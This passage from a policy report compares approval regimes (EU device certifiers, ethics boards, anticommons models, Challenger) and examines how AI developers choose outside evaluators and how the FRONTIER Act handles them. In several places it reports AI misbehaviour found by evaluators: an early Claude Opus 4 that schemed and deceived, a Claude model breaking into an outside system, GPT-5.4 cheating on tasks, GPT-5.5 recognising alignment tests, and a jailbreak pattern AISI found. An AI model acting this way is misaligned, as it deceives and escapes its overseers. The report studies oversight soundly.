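The EU also reduced the opportunities for shopping by removing certifiers. After the PIP scandal, national authorities and the European Commission began inspecting notified bodies together, and Schippers told the Dutch parliament in 2014 that ten had lost the right to certify devices. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports that the number working under the old directive fell from 75 to 58 over several years. Every notified body then had to qualify again under the new regulation, and only 11 had done so by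 February 2020. The number had risen to about 50 by 2025.

The remaining notified bodies had more to check, because the regulation requires stronger clinical evidence and a surprise visit to the manufacturer at least once every five years, and devices with old certificates needed new ones. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. A survey that year by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, found an average wait of 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as before. The German industry groups BVMed and VDGH say that many manufacturers struggled to find a notified body with capacity and stopped making some products. Manufacturers have an interest in lighter rules, but the EU took the problem seriously enough to postpone the deadline for replacing old certificates from 2024 to 2027 or 2028, depending on the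 device's risk.

The queue for reviews probably did more than Article 53 to discourage manufacturers from shopping around for a notified body. A notified body with a year's work waiting loses little by refusing a client, and a manufacturer that has waited a year for one review is reluctant to start again with another. But the backlog also kept old certificates in use for longer, including some issued under the rules whose weaknesses the fake hip had exposed.

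## Evidence on the cost of requiring every approval

Queues for European device certificates built up even though a manufacturer needs approval from only one notified body. When several overseers must all approve, their delays and demands can add up even if every overseer eventually says yes. Wrongly refusing safe systems is therefore only part of the downside of conjunctive approval. Some applicants will give up, or never apply, because getting all the approvals is too burdensome.

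### When each veto has a price

In Moscow in the 1990s, many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement. *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons* summarises the argument of the legal scholar Michael Heller, who called this the "kiosk paradox". He argued that too many people held rights over each shop, and any of them could block its use. Heller called this kind of situation, where many people can each keep others out and a useful thing goes unused, an anticommons. It is the opposite of a commons, such as a shared pasture, which people overuse because nobody can keep others out. Shops can also stand empty because of corruption or unclear laws, so the Moscow case illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

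In *Symmetric Tragedies*, Buchanan and Yoon (2000) turn Heller's idea into a pricing model. They imagine a parking lot beside a village, with free parking a mile away. If a space is worth $12 to a driver when the lot is nearly empty, and 10 cents less for every car in it, a single owner earns the most by charging $6. Sixty cars then park, and the owner takes in $360.

Now suppose that drivers need both a green permit from A and a red permit from B. If A and B charge $3 each, drivers still pay $6 and each seller earns $180. But if A raises the green price to $4, only ten drivers leave, and A earns $200. B's income falls to $150, but A has no reason to care about that loss. B has the same incentive to raise its price. Each seller's best price is $6 minus half of what the other charges, so prices settle at $4 each. Drivers then pay $8, 40 cars park, and each seller earns $160, less than the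 $180 each would earn if both charged $3.

With n sellers, each charges 12/(n + 1) dollars and 120/(n + 1) cars park.

| Permits needed | Price of each | Total price | Cars parked | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $6 | 60 | $360 |
| 2 | $4 | $8 | 40 | $320 |
| 3 | $3 | $9 | 30 | $270 |
| 5 | $2 | $10 | 20 | $200 |
| 11 | $1 | $11 | 10 | $110 |

When drivers need a permit from every seller, adding sellers lowers the price of each permit but raises the total price, and the lot empties. Overseers who must all approve could likewise deter a developer with their combined demands, even if each one's demands look modest.

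Buchanan and Yoon also work out the opposite case, which resembles disjunctive approval. If A and B can each let cars in without the other's consent, 80 cars park and the total income is again $320, so the loss is the same as when both must consent. The losses are equal only because the value of a space falls linearly as more cars park. If the last few cars could destroy the whole lot, letting in too many would be far worse than letting in too few.

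Overseers differ from the permit sellers in Buchanan and Yoon's model. They may be unable to keep the fees they charge, and Buchanan and Yoon point out that the law may let officials refuse only for good reason. But overseers often require tests, paperwork and months of waiting instead of money. Nobody receives what applicants lose this way, so the loss can be greater than when applicants pay money. The sellers could avoid the problem by setting prices together, but Buchanan and Yoon think such deals are less likely when an official cares about a cause and not about income. Overseers could still agree on one application form and one set of tests without giving up their vetoes.

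The model doesn't measure how much regulators waste. Buchanan and Yoon give examples, such as an investor in Sardinia who needed permits from several agencies for a seaside and hunting resort. They accept that environmental authorities have blocked some harmful projects as well as some good ones.

### Many ethics boards for one study

Medical research provides better measurements. Until recently, an American study at many sites usually needed approval from each site's ethics board, and all the boards reviewed much the same plan. Green and colleagues (2006) recorded the approval process for an observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs primary care clinics.

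The researchers had designed the study to qualify for a quick review. The boards at ten sites gave it one, the boards at 31 required a full review, one board exempted the study, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per site.

About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, some up to six times. But only 12% required any change to the study's substance or procedures. Most of the rest wanted different wording in the consent form. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. Green and colleagues concluded that the system caused delay and reduced protection.

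*The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study whose nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages. Yet the study's essential procedures never changed substantially, and no participant suffered an adverse incident.

Both studies were observational and carried little risk, so the extra reviews had little harm to prevent. The results may not apply to a dangerous drug or device, and in GAO's undercover test two boards rejected a trial that a third approved. Each board could also close only its own site, so the arrangement was not fully conjunctive. The figures are therefore better evidence of the burden of repeated review than of the burden of vetoes. For AI, the closest parallel would be many states each reviewing the same model.

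Boards cause only part of the delay. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a quality improvement study through 14 boards, which took an average of 14 days to approve it. The local researchers had taken an average of 45 days to submit their applications, perhaps because the rules were unclear. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* describes a committee at one institution that was slower than the others because it repeated the FDA's scientific review of study plans, which the committee could not change. After its chair received extra training, its approval times matched those of the other committees.

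### What a single board achieved

In January 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring a single ethics board to review most of the multi-site studies it funds. A similar rule for other federally funded research took effect in January 2020. According to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, the main aim was to remove duplicate reviews without weakening protections for participants.

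By March 2023, more than 1,080 organisations had signed a standard agreement that lets them rely on another institution's board. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) describes one research network whose single boards had supported more than 70 studies.

The evidence that this saved time is much weaker. *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* reports that data on the benefits are scarce and opinion is divided. A trial described in *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic* started two months late because approval through a single board took so long. Some institutions did their own detailed review before handing over to the single board. One asked for a change after handing over, which delayed recruitment there by another seven weeks.

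*Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, part of a dispute about whether ethics boards delay trials, cites a large study in which the median wait for a central board's approval was 216 days. That is shorter than the 286 days in Green and colleagues' study, but the two studies covered different kinds of research and measured the wait from different starting points. Removing a veto evidently saves little time if the body that held it still does its own review. None of these sources measures whether participants' safety changed.

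Who chooses the board also matters more when there is only one. Under the federal rule, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Cooperative Research*, the agency supporting the research names the board, or the lead institution proposes one subject to the agency's approval. The institution could therefore look for a lenient board to propose.

The FDA proposed a similar rule for company-funded trials in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), but it was still not in place in 2026. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) reported in June that requiring a single board for multi-site industry trials would still take formal rulemaking.

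### Overseers who rely on each other

Requiring more approvals may not add much safety, because an overseer who knows that others will check the same system has less reason to check it carefully. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes university documents that sometimes came out of a long series of reviews with glaring errors, apparently because everyone assumed that somebody else would read them closely.

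Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models a team whose members each look for the same error and are all punished if they all miss it. Checking carefully takes effort, and each member chooses how much to make. Adding a member always makes the others less careful, because a mistake by one of them is then less likely to matter.

The overall effect depends on how quickly the required effort rises as checking becomes more careful. Suppose an overseer working alone would miss 20% of unsafe systems. Three overseers who each kept up that effort and made independent mistakes would together miss only 0.8%, as in the earlier example. But if halving an overseer's miss rate always takes the same amount of extra effort, however low the rate already is, then by Cheng's condition each of the three relaxes until it misses 58% of unsafe systems. Together they then miss 20%, the same as one overseer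 working alone.

If each halving of the miss rate takes twice as much effort as the one before, the three together miss about 9%, which is better than one overseer but about eleven times the rate the simple calculation gives. Cheng shows that adding members can make the team worse, but only if each further halving takes less effort than the one before. That seems unusual, since inspectors normally do the easy checks first.

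*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) also models government agencies that choose their own effort. In the model, duplicate agencies help most when none shares the aims of the politicians in charge. If one does, the others may leave the work to it. A government might therefore gain little by adding a second evaluator to back up a safety institute already known for thoroughness.

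Neither model measures how much real overseers relax. In Cheng's model, the incentive to relax comes from punishing everyone equally for a shared failure. A regulator could weaken it by recording what each overseer checked and penalising those who missed something they should have found. The regulator could also keep overseers from learning how many others are reviewing the system.

### Gates that give way under pressure

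Strict approval also fails if applicants or politicians find a way around it. Heimann analysed NASA's launch reviews as a trade-off between launching an unsafe shuttle and delaying a safe one. Before the loss of Challenger in January 1986, pressure to avoid delays weakened the checks against unsafe launches. Heimann describes the same conflict at the FDA in *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies*. Politicians tell both agencies not to hold up valuable technology, but also expect them to prevent every major accident.

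The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's safety checks had deteriorated. Safety staff shrank at the Marshall centre, which managed the shuttle's boosters, as flights increased. The safety offices at Marshall and at the Kennedy launch centre reported to managers whose work they were supposed to check. In 1983, NASA also stopped requiring project offices to report many safety problems to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, to streamline a system it now considered operational.

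Some vetoes still existed on paper. After serious damage to a booster's O-ring seals in 1985, Marshall placed a formal constraint on the next six launches. The booster project's manager regularly waived it, and nobody told more senior managers that it existed. The night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. After Marshall managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion. Challenger broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

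Delay wasn't the only cause of the Challenger disaster. Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, also blames knowledge that stayed within separate parts of NASA and a culture that had come to accept unexpected test results. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, traces the disaster to the Apollo programme, when managers stopped estimating the chance of a fatal accident. They dropped this check because the estimates were so alarming, not because it was slow.

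The case therefore supports making checks better able to withstand pressure as much as it supports having fewer of them. NASA responded by strengthening the check, creating a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator.

Pressure to loosen a strict approval requirement can also be justified. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because patients were dying while drugs awaited approval, and in 1992 the agency adopted a faster route for drugs for serious illnesses. Applicants can also avoid a requirement without changing it, so a rule that blocks too much may protect less than a milder one that people obey. Researchers can leave a hospital out of a study if its review board is slow, and an AI developer that needs several approvals to release a model might instead use it internally for months if the law covers only release.

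### When delay is cheap

Defenders of conjunctive approval can reply that several months of delay may be worth accepting to avoid an irreversible catastrophe, since a company can still release a delayed system later. For the same reason, unanimity among three overseers was the best rule when a false approval was more than about 23 times as bad as a false rejection.

The delay that an extra review justifies depends on how much it reduces the chance of harm, as well as on how large the harm could be. Suppose a system would bring benefits worth $1 billion a month, and the worst accident would cost $1 trillion. If another overseer lowers the probability of that accident by 0.1 percentage points, its review is worth a month's delay. If it mostly repeats the other overseers' mistakes and lowers the probability by only 0.01 percentage points, its review is worth about three days. If the harm is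 treated as infinite, the same reasoning would justify adding overseers forever, including ones that contribute almost nothing.

The reply also depends on the losses from waiting being reversible. A patient who dies before a treatment arrives can't benefit from it later. If an AI system would speed up medical research or help defend hospitals against hackers, delaying it could also do permanent harm. That harm may still be much smaller than the catastrophe, but it grows with every month of waiting.

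Finally, a delay helps only if it keeps the danger away. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system during the delay, or the developer moves to a country with fewer checks, the public suffers the downsides of waiting and still faces the accident. The argument for several vetoes is strongest when they cover every developer that could cause the harm and each overseer looks for something the others might miss.

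## How outside evaluators of AI models are chosen in practice

Unlike ethics boards and notified bodies, outside evaluators of AI models usually can't refuse an applicant. They test a model or check the developer's own account of its risks, report what they find, and leave the decision to the developer. Because they are in effect advisers, approval is neither conjunctive nor disjunctive, and the developer may go ahead whether its evaluators all approve, all object or disagree with each other.

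It matters who picks outside evaluators because customers, investors and lawmakers read their findings. Several bills would also license such organisations and attach legal benefits to their verdicts, and the terms that developers and evaluators agree on now could easily carry over into that system.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States are taxpayer-funded public bodies, and a developer can't hire a more lenient national tester to replace either one. But the developer can decline to take part, because both bodies have relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. CAISI's predecessor signed such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

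Britain and the United States also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members are developing common ways to measure what advanced models can do. Common methods make results easier to compare, but they make it more likely that all ten members will miss the same danger.

AISI has found serious faults. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that made GPT-5.5 produce forbidden cybersecurity content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI presents this as an example of thorough testing and mentions no delay to the model. AISI also publishes its own reports, including one about an incident during its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic promised a separate analysis of that incident in *An alignment assessment of recent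 cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### METR and Apollo Research

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but developers do give it access and a large amount of free model use, both of which are valuable. AISI is among its funders, and METR has a small contract with the European AI Office, so public and private testers are less separate than they look.

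Most of METR's work on particular models depends on the developer's cooperation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and 12 of them were partnerships. The other three covered downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR can test a downloadable model without permission, but it needs an invitation to test one before release, when a warning would be most useful.

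The terms of these invitations changed quickly in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study AI agents used inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's summary. The companies could then decide which confidential evidence METR could publish, but couldn't edit its conclusions.

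In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consultancy that also helps companies adopt Anthropic's models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six METR staff publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* explains that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

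OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive or undermine their overseers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

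Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access, and that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo couldn't determine whether the models would act against users. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Unlike METR, Apollo also has a commercial side, offering a product for monitoring AI systems.

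| Engagement | What the evaluator could examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and confidential evidence | Companies chose which confidential evidence METR could print |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| METR's study of faster AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The internal report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
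| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto |
| Apollo's team inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Limited access for four months | Apollo can publicly explain its limits |

In 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. This is the clearest known case of an evaluator advising against a release. Anthropic released a later version, saying it had largely fixed a fault in the early one. Apollo's advice may well have mattered, but Anthropic decided what counted as a sufficient fix and didn't need Apollo's approval for the final version.

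### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are acceptably low, and it invites METR to check parts of the argument. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

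Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

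The terms favoured Anthropic, which supplied the only evidence, its own internal report, and could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they reworded and clarified some points after hearing from Anthropic but changed none of their conclusions. METR had no veto over Anthropic's models, and its review couldn't have delayed them because it came out on 20 October, three months after the date of the models it covered.

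It is hard to say how METR would have voted if its approval had been required. Its best guess was that the risk was low, which suggests a yes, but it also thought that Anthropic had not made a strong enough case. Its vote would have depended on whether the law required evaluators to refuse unless the developer had shown the model to be safe, or to approve unless somebody had shown it to be dangerous. The models of honest overseers leave this out because each overseer simply reports yes or no. An approval law would have to specify which rule applies, because otherwise two equally skilled evaluators who interpreted the evidence the same way could vote differently.

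METR (2026) was blunter in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The review appeared in May, months after the model went on sale. METR later published an updated version of the review alongside the original.

In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones, so the filing doesn't show whether METR's review influenced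 it.

METR published that review with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence.

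SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the criticism about authority is right, because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

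But outside scrutiny can change what a developer does even when the evaluator has no veto. While Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR in August 2026, it noticed a set that its earlier search for security incidents had missed. The set included a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system, and Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. Scrutiny had a milder effect in the 2025 exchange over Anthropic's pilot risk report, when METR asked for more evidence and both sides revised their documents several times.

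### Why developers want to choose specialists

Developers justify their choice of evaluators mainly by the evaluators' skill. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessment can, in the right circumstances, confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method and supply expertise the developer lacks. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and who own no shares in the company they evaluate. It adds that some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish.

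There is a strong case for choosing evaluators for their skill, because a clumsy test can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. OpenAI gives an example of each. When AISI let models use ten times as much computation in simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so an evaluator using less computation would have underestimated the danger. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of them.

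OpenAI now asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least one test through Codex, its own coding tool. Although this gives OpenAI some influence over how its own models are tested, it should mostly make them look more capable, and so more dangerous. But evaluators who all start from the developer's guidance may overlook the same things the developer does.

A regulator, rather than the developer, could make the final choice by drawing up a list of qualified evaluators and assigning one by lot, as Italy did for its larger municipalities. For the most specialised tests, the pool might be so small that the lottery would change little.

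### Is there evaluator shopping in AI?

There seems to be no public case of an AI developer dropping an evaluator for being too strict, or taking a model to a second evaluator because the first objected. The closest documented practice is Meta's repeated private testing on Chatbot Arena, which involved only one evaluator.

Some of the evidence, though, suggests that developers don't always seek lenient evaluators. Anthropic gave METR more access five months after METR criticised the company's February report, and OpenAI invited both METR and Apollo after years of unflattering findings about its models.

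This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer currently has little to gain from shopping for an evaluator. A bad report may embarrass the developer, but it can release the model anyway. If an evaluator's certificate brought legal protection, developers would have a reason to care who issued it, as companies do with audit opinions. Shopping would also be hard to detect. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that developers usually grant deep access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that they have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

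The conditions for evaluator shopping already exist, though nobody has shown that developers exploit them. The most important is probably that evaluators depend on developers for future access. METR charges nothing, so a developer can't threaten to withhold a fee, but it can decline to invite METR back. If being chosen biases evaluators more than being paid does, as the laboratory results of Pensamiento and Valdés suggest, METR solves the smaller problem by refusing company money. The common fund that Tech Policy Press proposes would solve the same problem, and under that plan the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would convene the founding members.

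A second weakness is that engagements can go unreported. Under the terms of METR's October review, Anthropic could have blocked publication of the whole review. A developer that can cancel or withhold a review can try several evaluators and publish only the most favorable result.

A developer can also quote a published review selectively. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a test in which the model had reason to think that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. It answered correctly anyway, which suggests that it wasn't hiding its abilities. But in 52% of these cases its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was being tested for alignment, compared with none for the other versions tested. OpenAI reported both results, but quoting only the first would have sounded much more reassuring. Similarly, summarizing METR's October review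 as "METR agreed that the risk was low" would be accurate but would leave out most of what matters.

### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. It bars developers from controlling evaluators organisationally or financially, and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to the standard.

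Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the rules have many loopholes. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not jobs they have just left, past consulting or pending job offers. Scientific journals normally ask about several past years, and *PNAS* asks about 48 months.

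Bak-Coleman gives two real examples. One member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Another METR researcher, credited on the Frontier Risk Report, had recently left OpenAI, which the report covered, but its checklist doesn't show this. Neither example is evidence of a biased finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the first is METR's own disclosures page, so METR had told readers more than the checklist required.

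Another objection is that a developer's competitor may own part of the evaluator. AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a competitor, and the evaluator would only have to disclose the competitor's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control. If such a stake did create a bias, it would presumably make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI, whereas shopping for evaluators rewards leniency. Excessive harshness would matter more if Goodfire had a veto.

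Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1's treatment of relatives, friends and colleagues, says AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and argues that it can't deal with the incentive created by future access. The last problem is the hardest to fix, because evaluators who disclose more still depend on AI companies for future access. The gap on recent employment would be easy to close. Asking about the past four years needn't exclude anyone from a field with few experts, since the journals' rule requires only disclosure.

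The exchange began only on 28 November, when Bak-Coleman published a first post about the forum's ties to the AI industry. People involved in the project responded by citing AEF-1 as their guidelines on independence. The detailed criticism followed on 3 December.

### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further than AEF-1 by proposing a system of private auditors. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which could gain work from such a system. The proposal covers the models companies sell, as well as their security, decision-making and internal use of AI.

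The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence readers can place in them. At level 1, which the paper treats as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers. It says that nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

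These labels would help readers distinguish between a review of one internal document and a months-long investigation. They wouldn't show how strict the auditor was, since two auditors could examine a company equally deeply and still accept very different levels of risk.

For that reason, the plan to oversee the auditors is as important as the levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could punish bad auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a developer. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report even if the public saw a shortened one.

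The paper also calls for standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Such terms could stop a developer from cancelling a review that was going badly or rewarding a lenient auditor with better access. They would do less to stop a developer from choosing the most lenient accredited auditor at the start. In Gujarat, the threat of losing their certificates did not keep pollution auditors honest.

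## How AI laws and bills combine approvals

Very few AI laws or bills would make a developer wait for an outside evaluator's approval before releasing a model. Most would require an outside assessment and give a government department or a court the power to act on it. An evaluator's refusal then has effect only if that department or court agrees.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan.

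Its strictest rules cover developers that have taken in more than $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO to assess its safety policies and how it monitors and responds to risks. The duty also covers models the developer uses only internally, so a company couldn't avoid assessment by delaying a release.

The IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and, at the same time, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish the report with redactions.

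None of these steps stops a release. A developer that withholds access or fails to respond faces fines of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's regulations might make some corrections compulsory. Unless they do, an IVO that finds a serious but distant danger can only advise the developer, and the government also sees that advice.

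However, if the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, a cyberattack, a loss of control or similar causes.

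A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. Except for constitutional challenges, courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one. A federal court in Washington can then overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. An order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and it normally covers modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer would therefore find it hard to escape a refusal by retraining the model a little or moving it to a subsidiary.

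The bill gives this veto to the Secretary alone. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. No other federal official, including the president, could stop a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If five IVOs in turn called a model dangerous and the Secretary disagreed, the developer could release it.

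### Changing verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The bill has no rules on dismissing, changing or rotating IVOs. It doesn't require a developer to explain a change, or a new IVO to ask the old one what it found. The Under Secretary could add such rules, because the bill authorises any regulation reasonably necessary for licensing and overseeing IVOs. As introduced, the bill lets a developer replace an IVO that has written an unfavourable report, although the government would already have the report and would soon learn the new IVO's name.

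If a developer dismissed its IVO in the fifth month, before the IVO's first report, the government would have learned nothing from the IVO unless it had found an imminent danger. Companies that shopped for audit opinions often timed dismissals similarly, so developers might well exploit this gap. Requiring a final report within a few days of dismissal would close most of it.

The bill also allows IVOs to differ considerably. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary must set. The legal standard is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two IVOs could agree on the chance of a disaster but disagree about whether a model meets the standard, because one expects the model to cure more diseases.

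An unusual licensing rule works against this leniency. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to make. An IVO therefore has a reason to put its doubts in writing, even when the client would prefer otherwise. It may also have a reason to list every conceivable flaw, which would make the reports less useful.

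Losing its licence would be almost the only penalty an IVO faced. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The threat of a similar penalty did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, but the FRONTIER Act also allows something like the repeat measurements that researchers later added there. At any time, the Under Secretary may require a developer to obtain, or a licensed IVO to produce, a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This check would be much more valuable if the government picked the second IVO, but the bill leaves that open.

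Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would have a second outside reviewer, an auditor who checks each year whether they follow their own safety policies. Neither reviewer could block anything. The bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result, but it does not require the auditor to be licensed.

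### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes an unfinished text with an empty findings section and penalties still in brackets, and notes that the 37-page draft does not name Anthropic. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, saying that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices.

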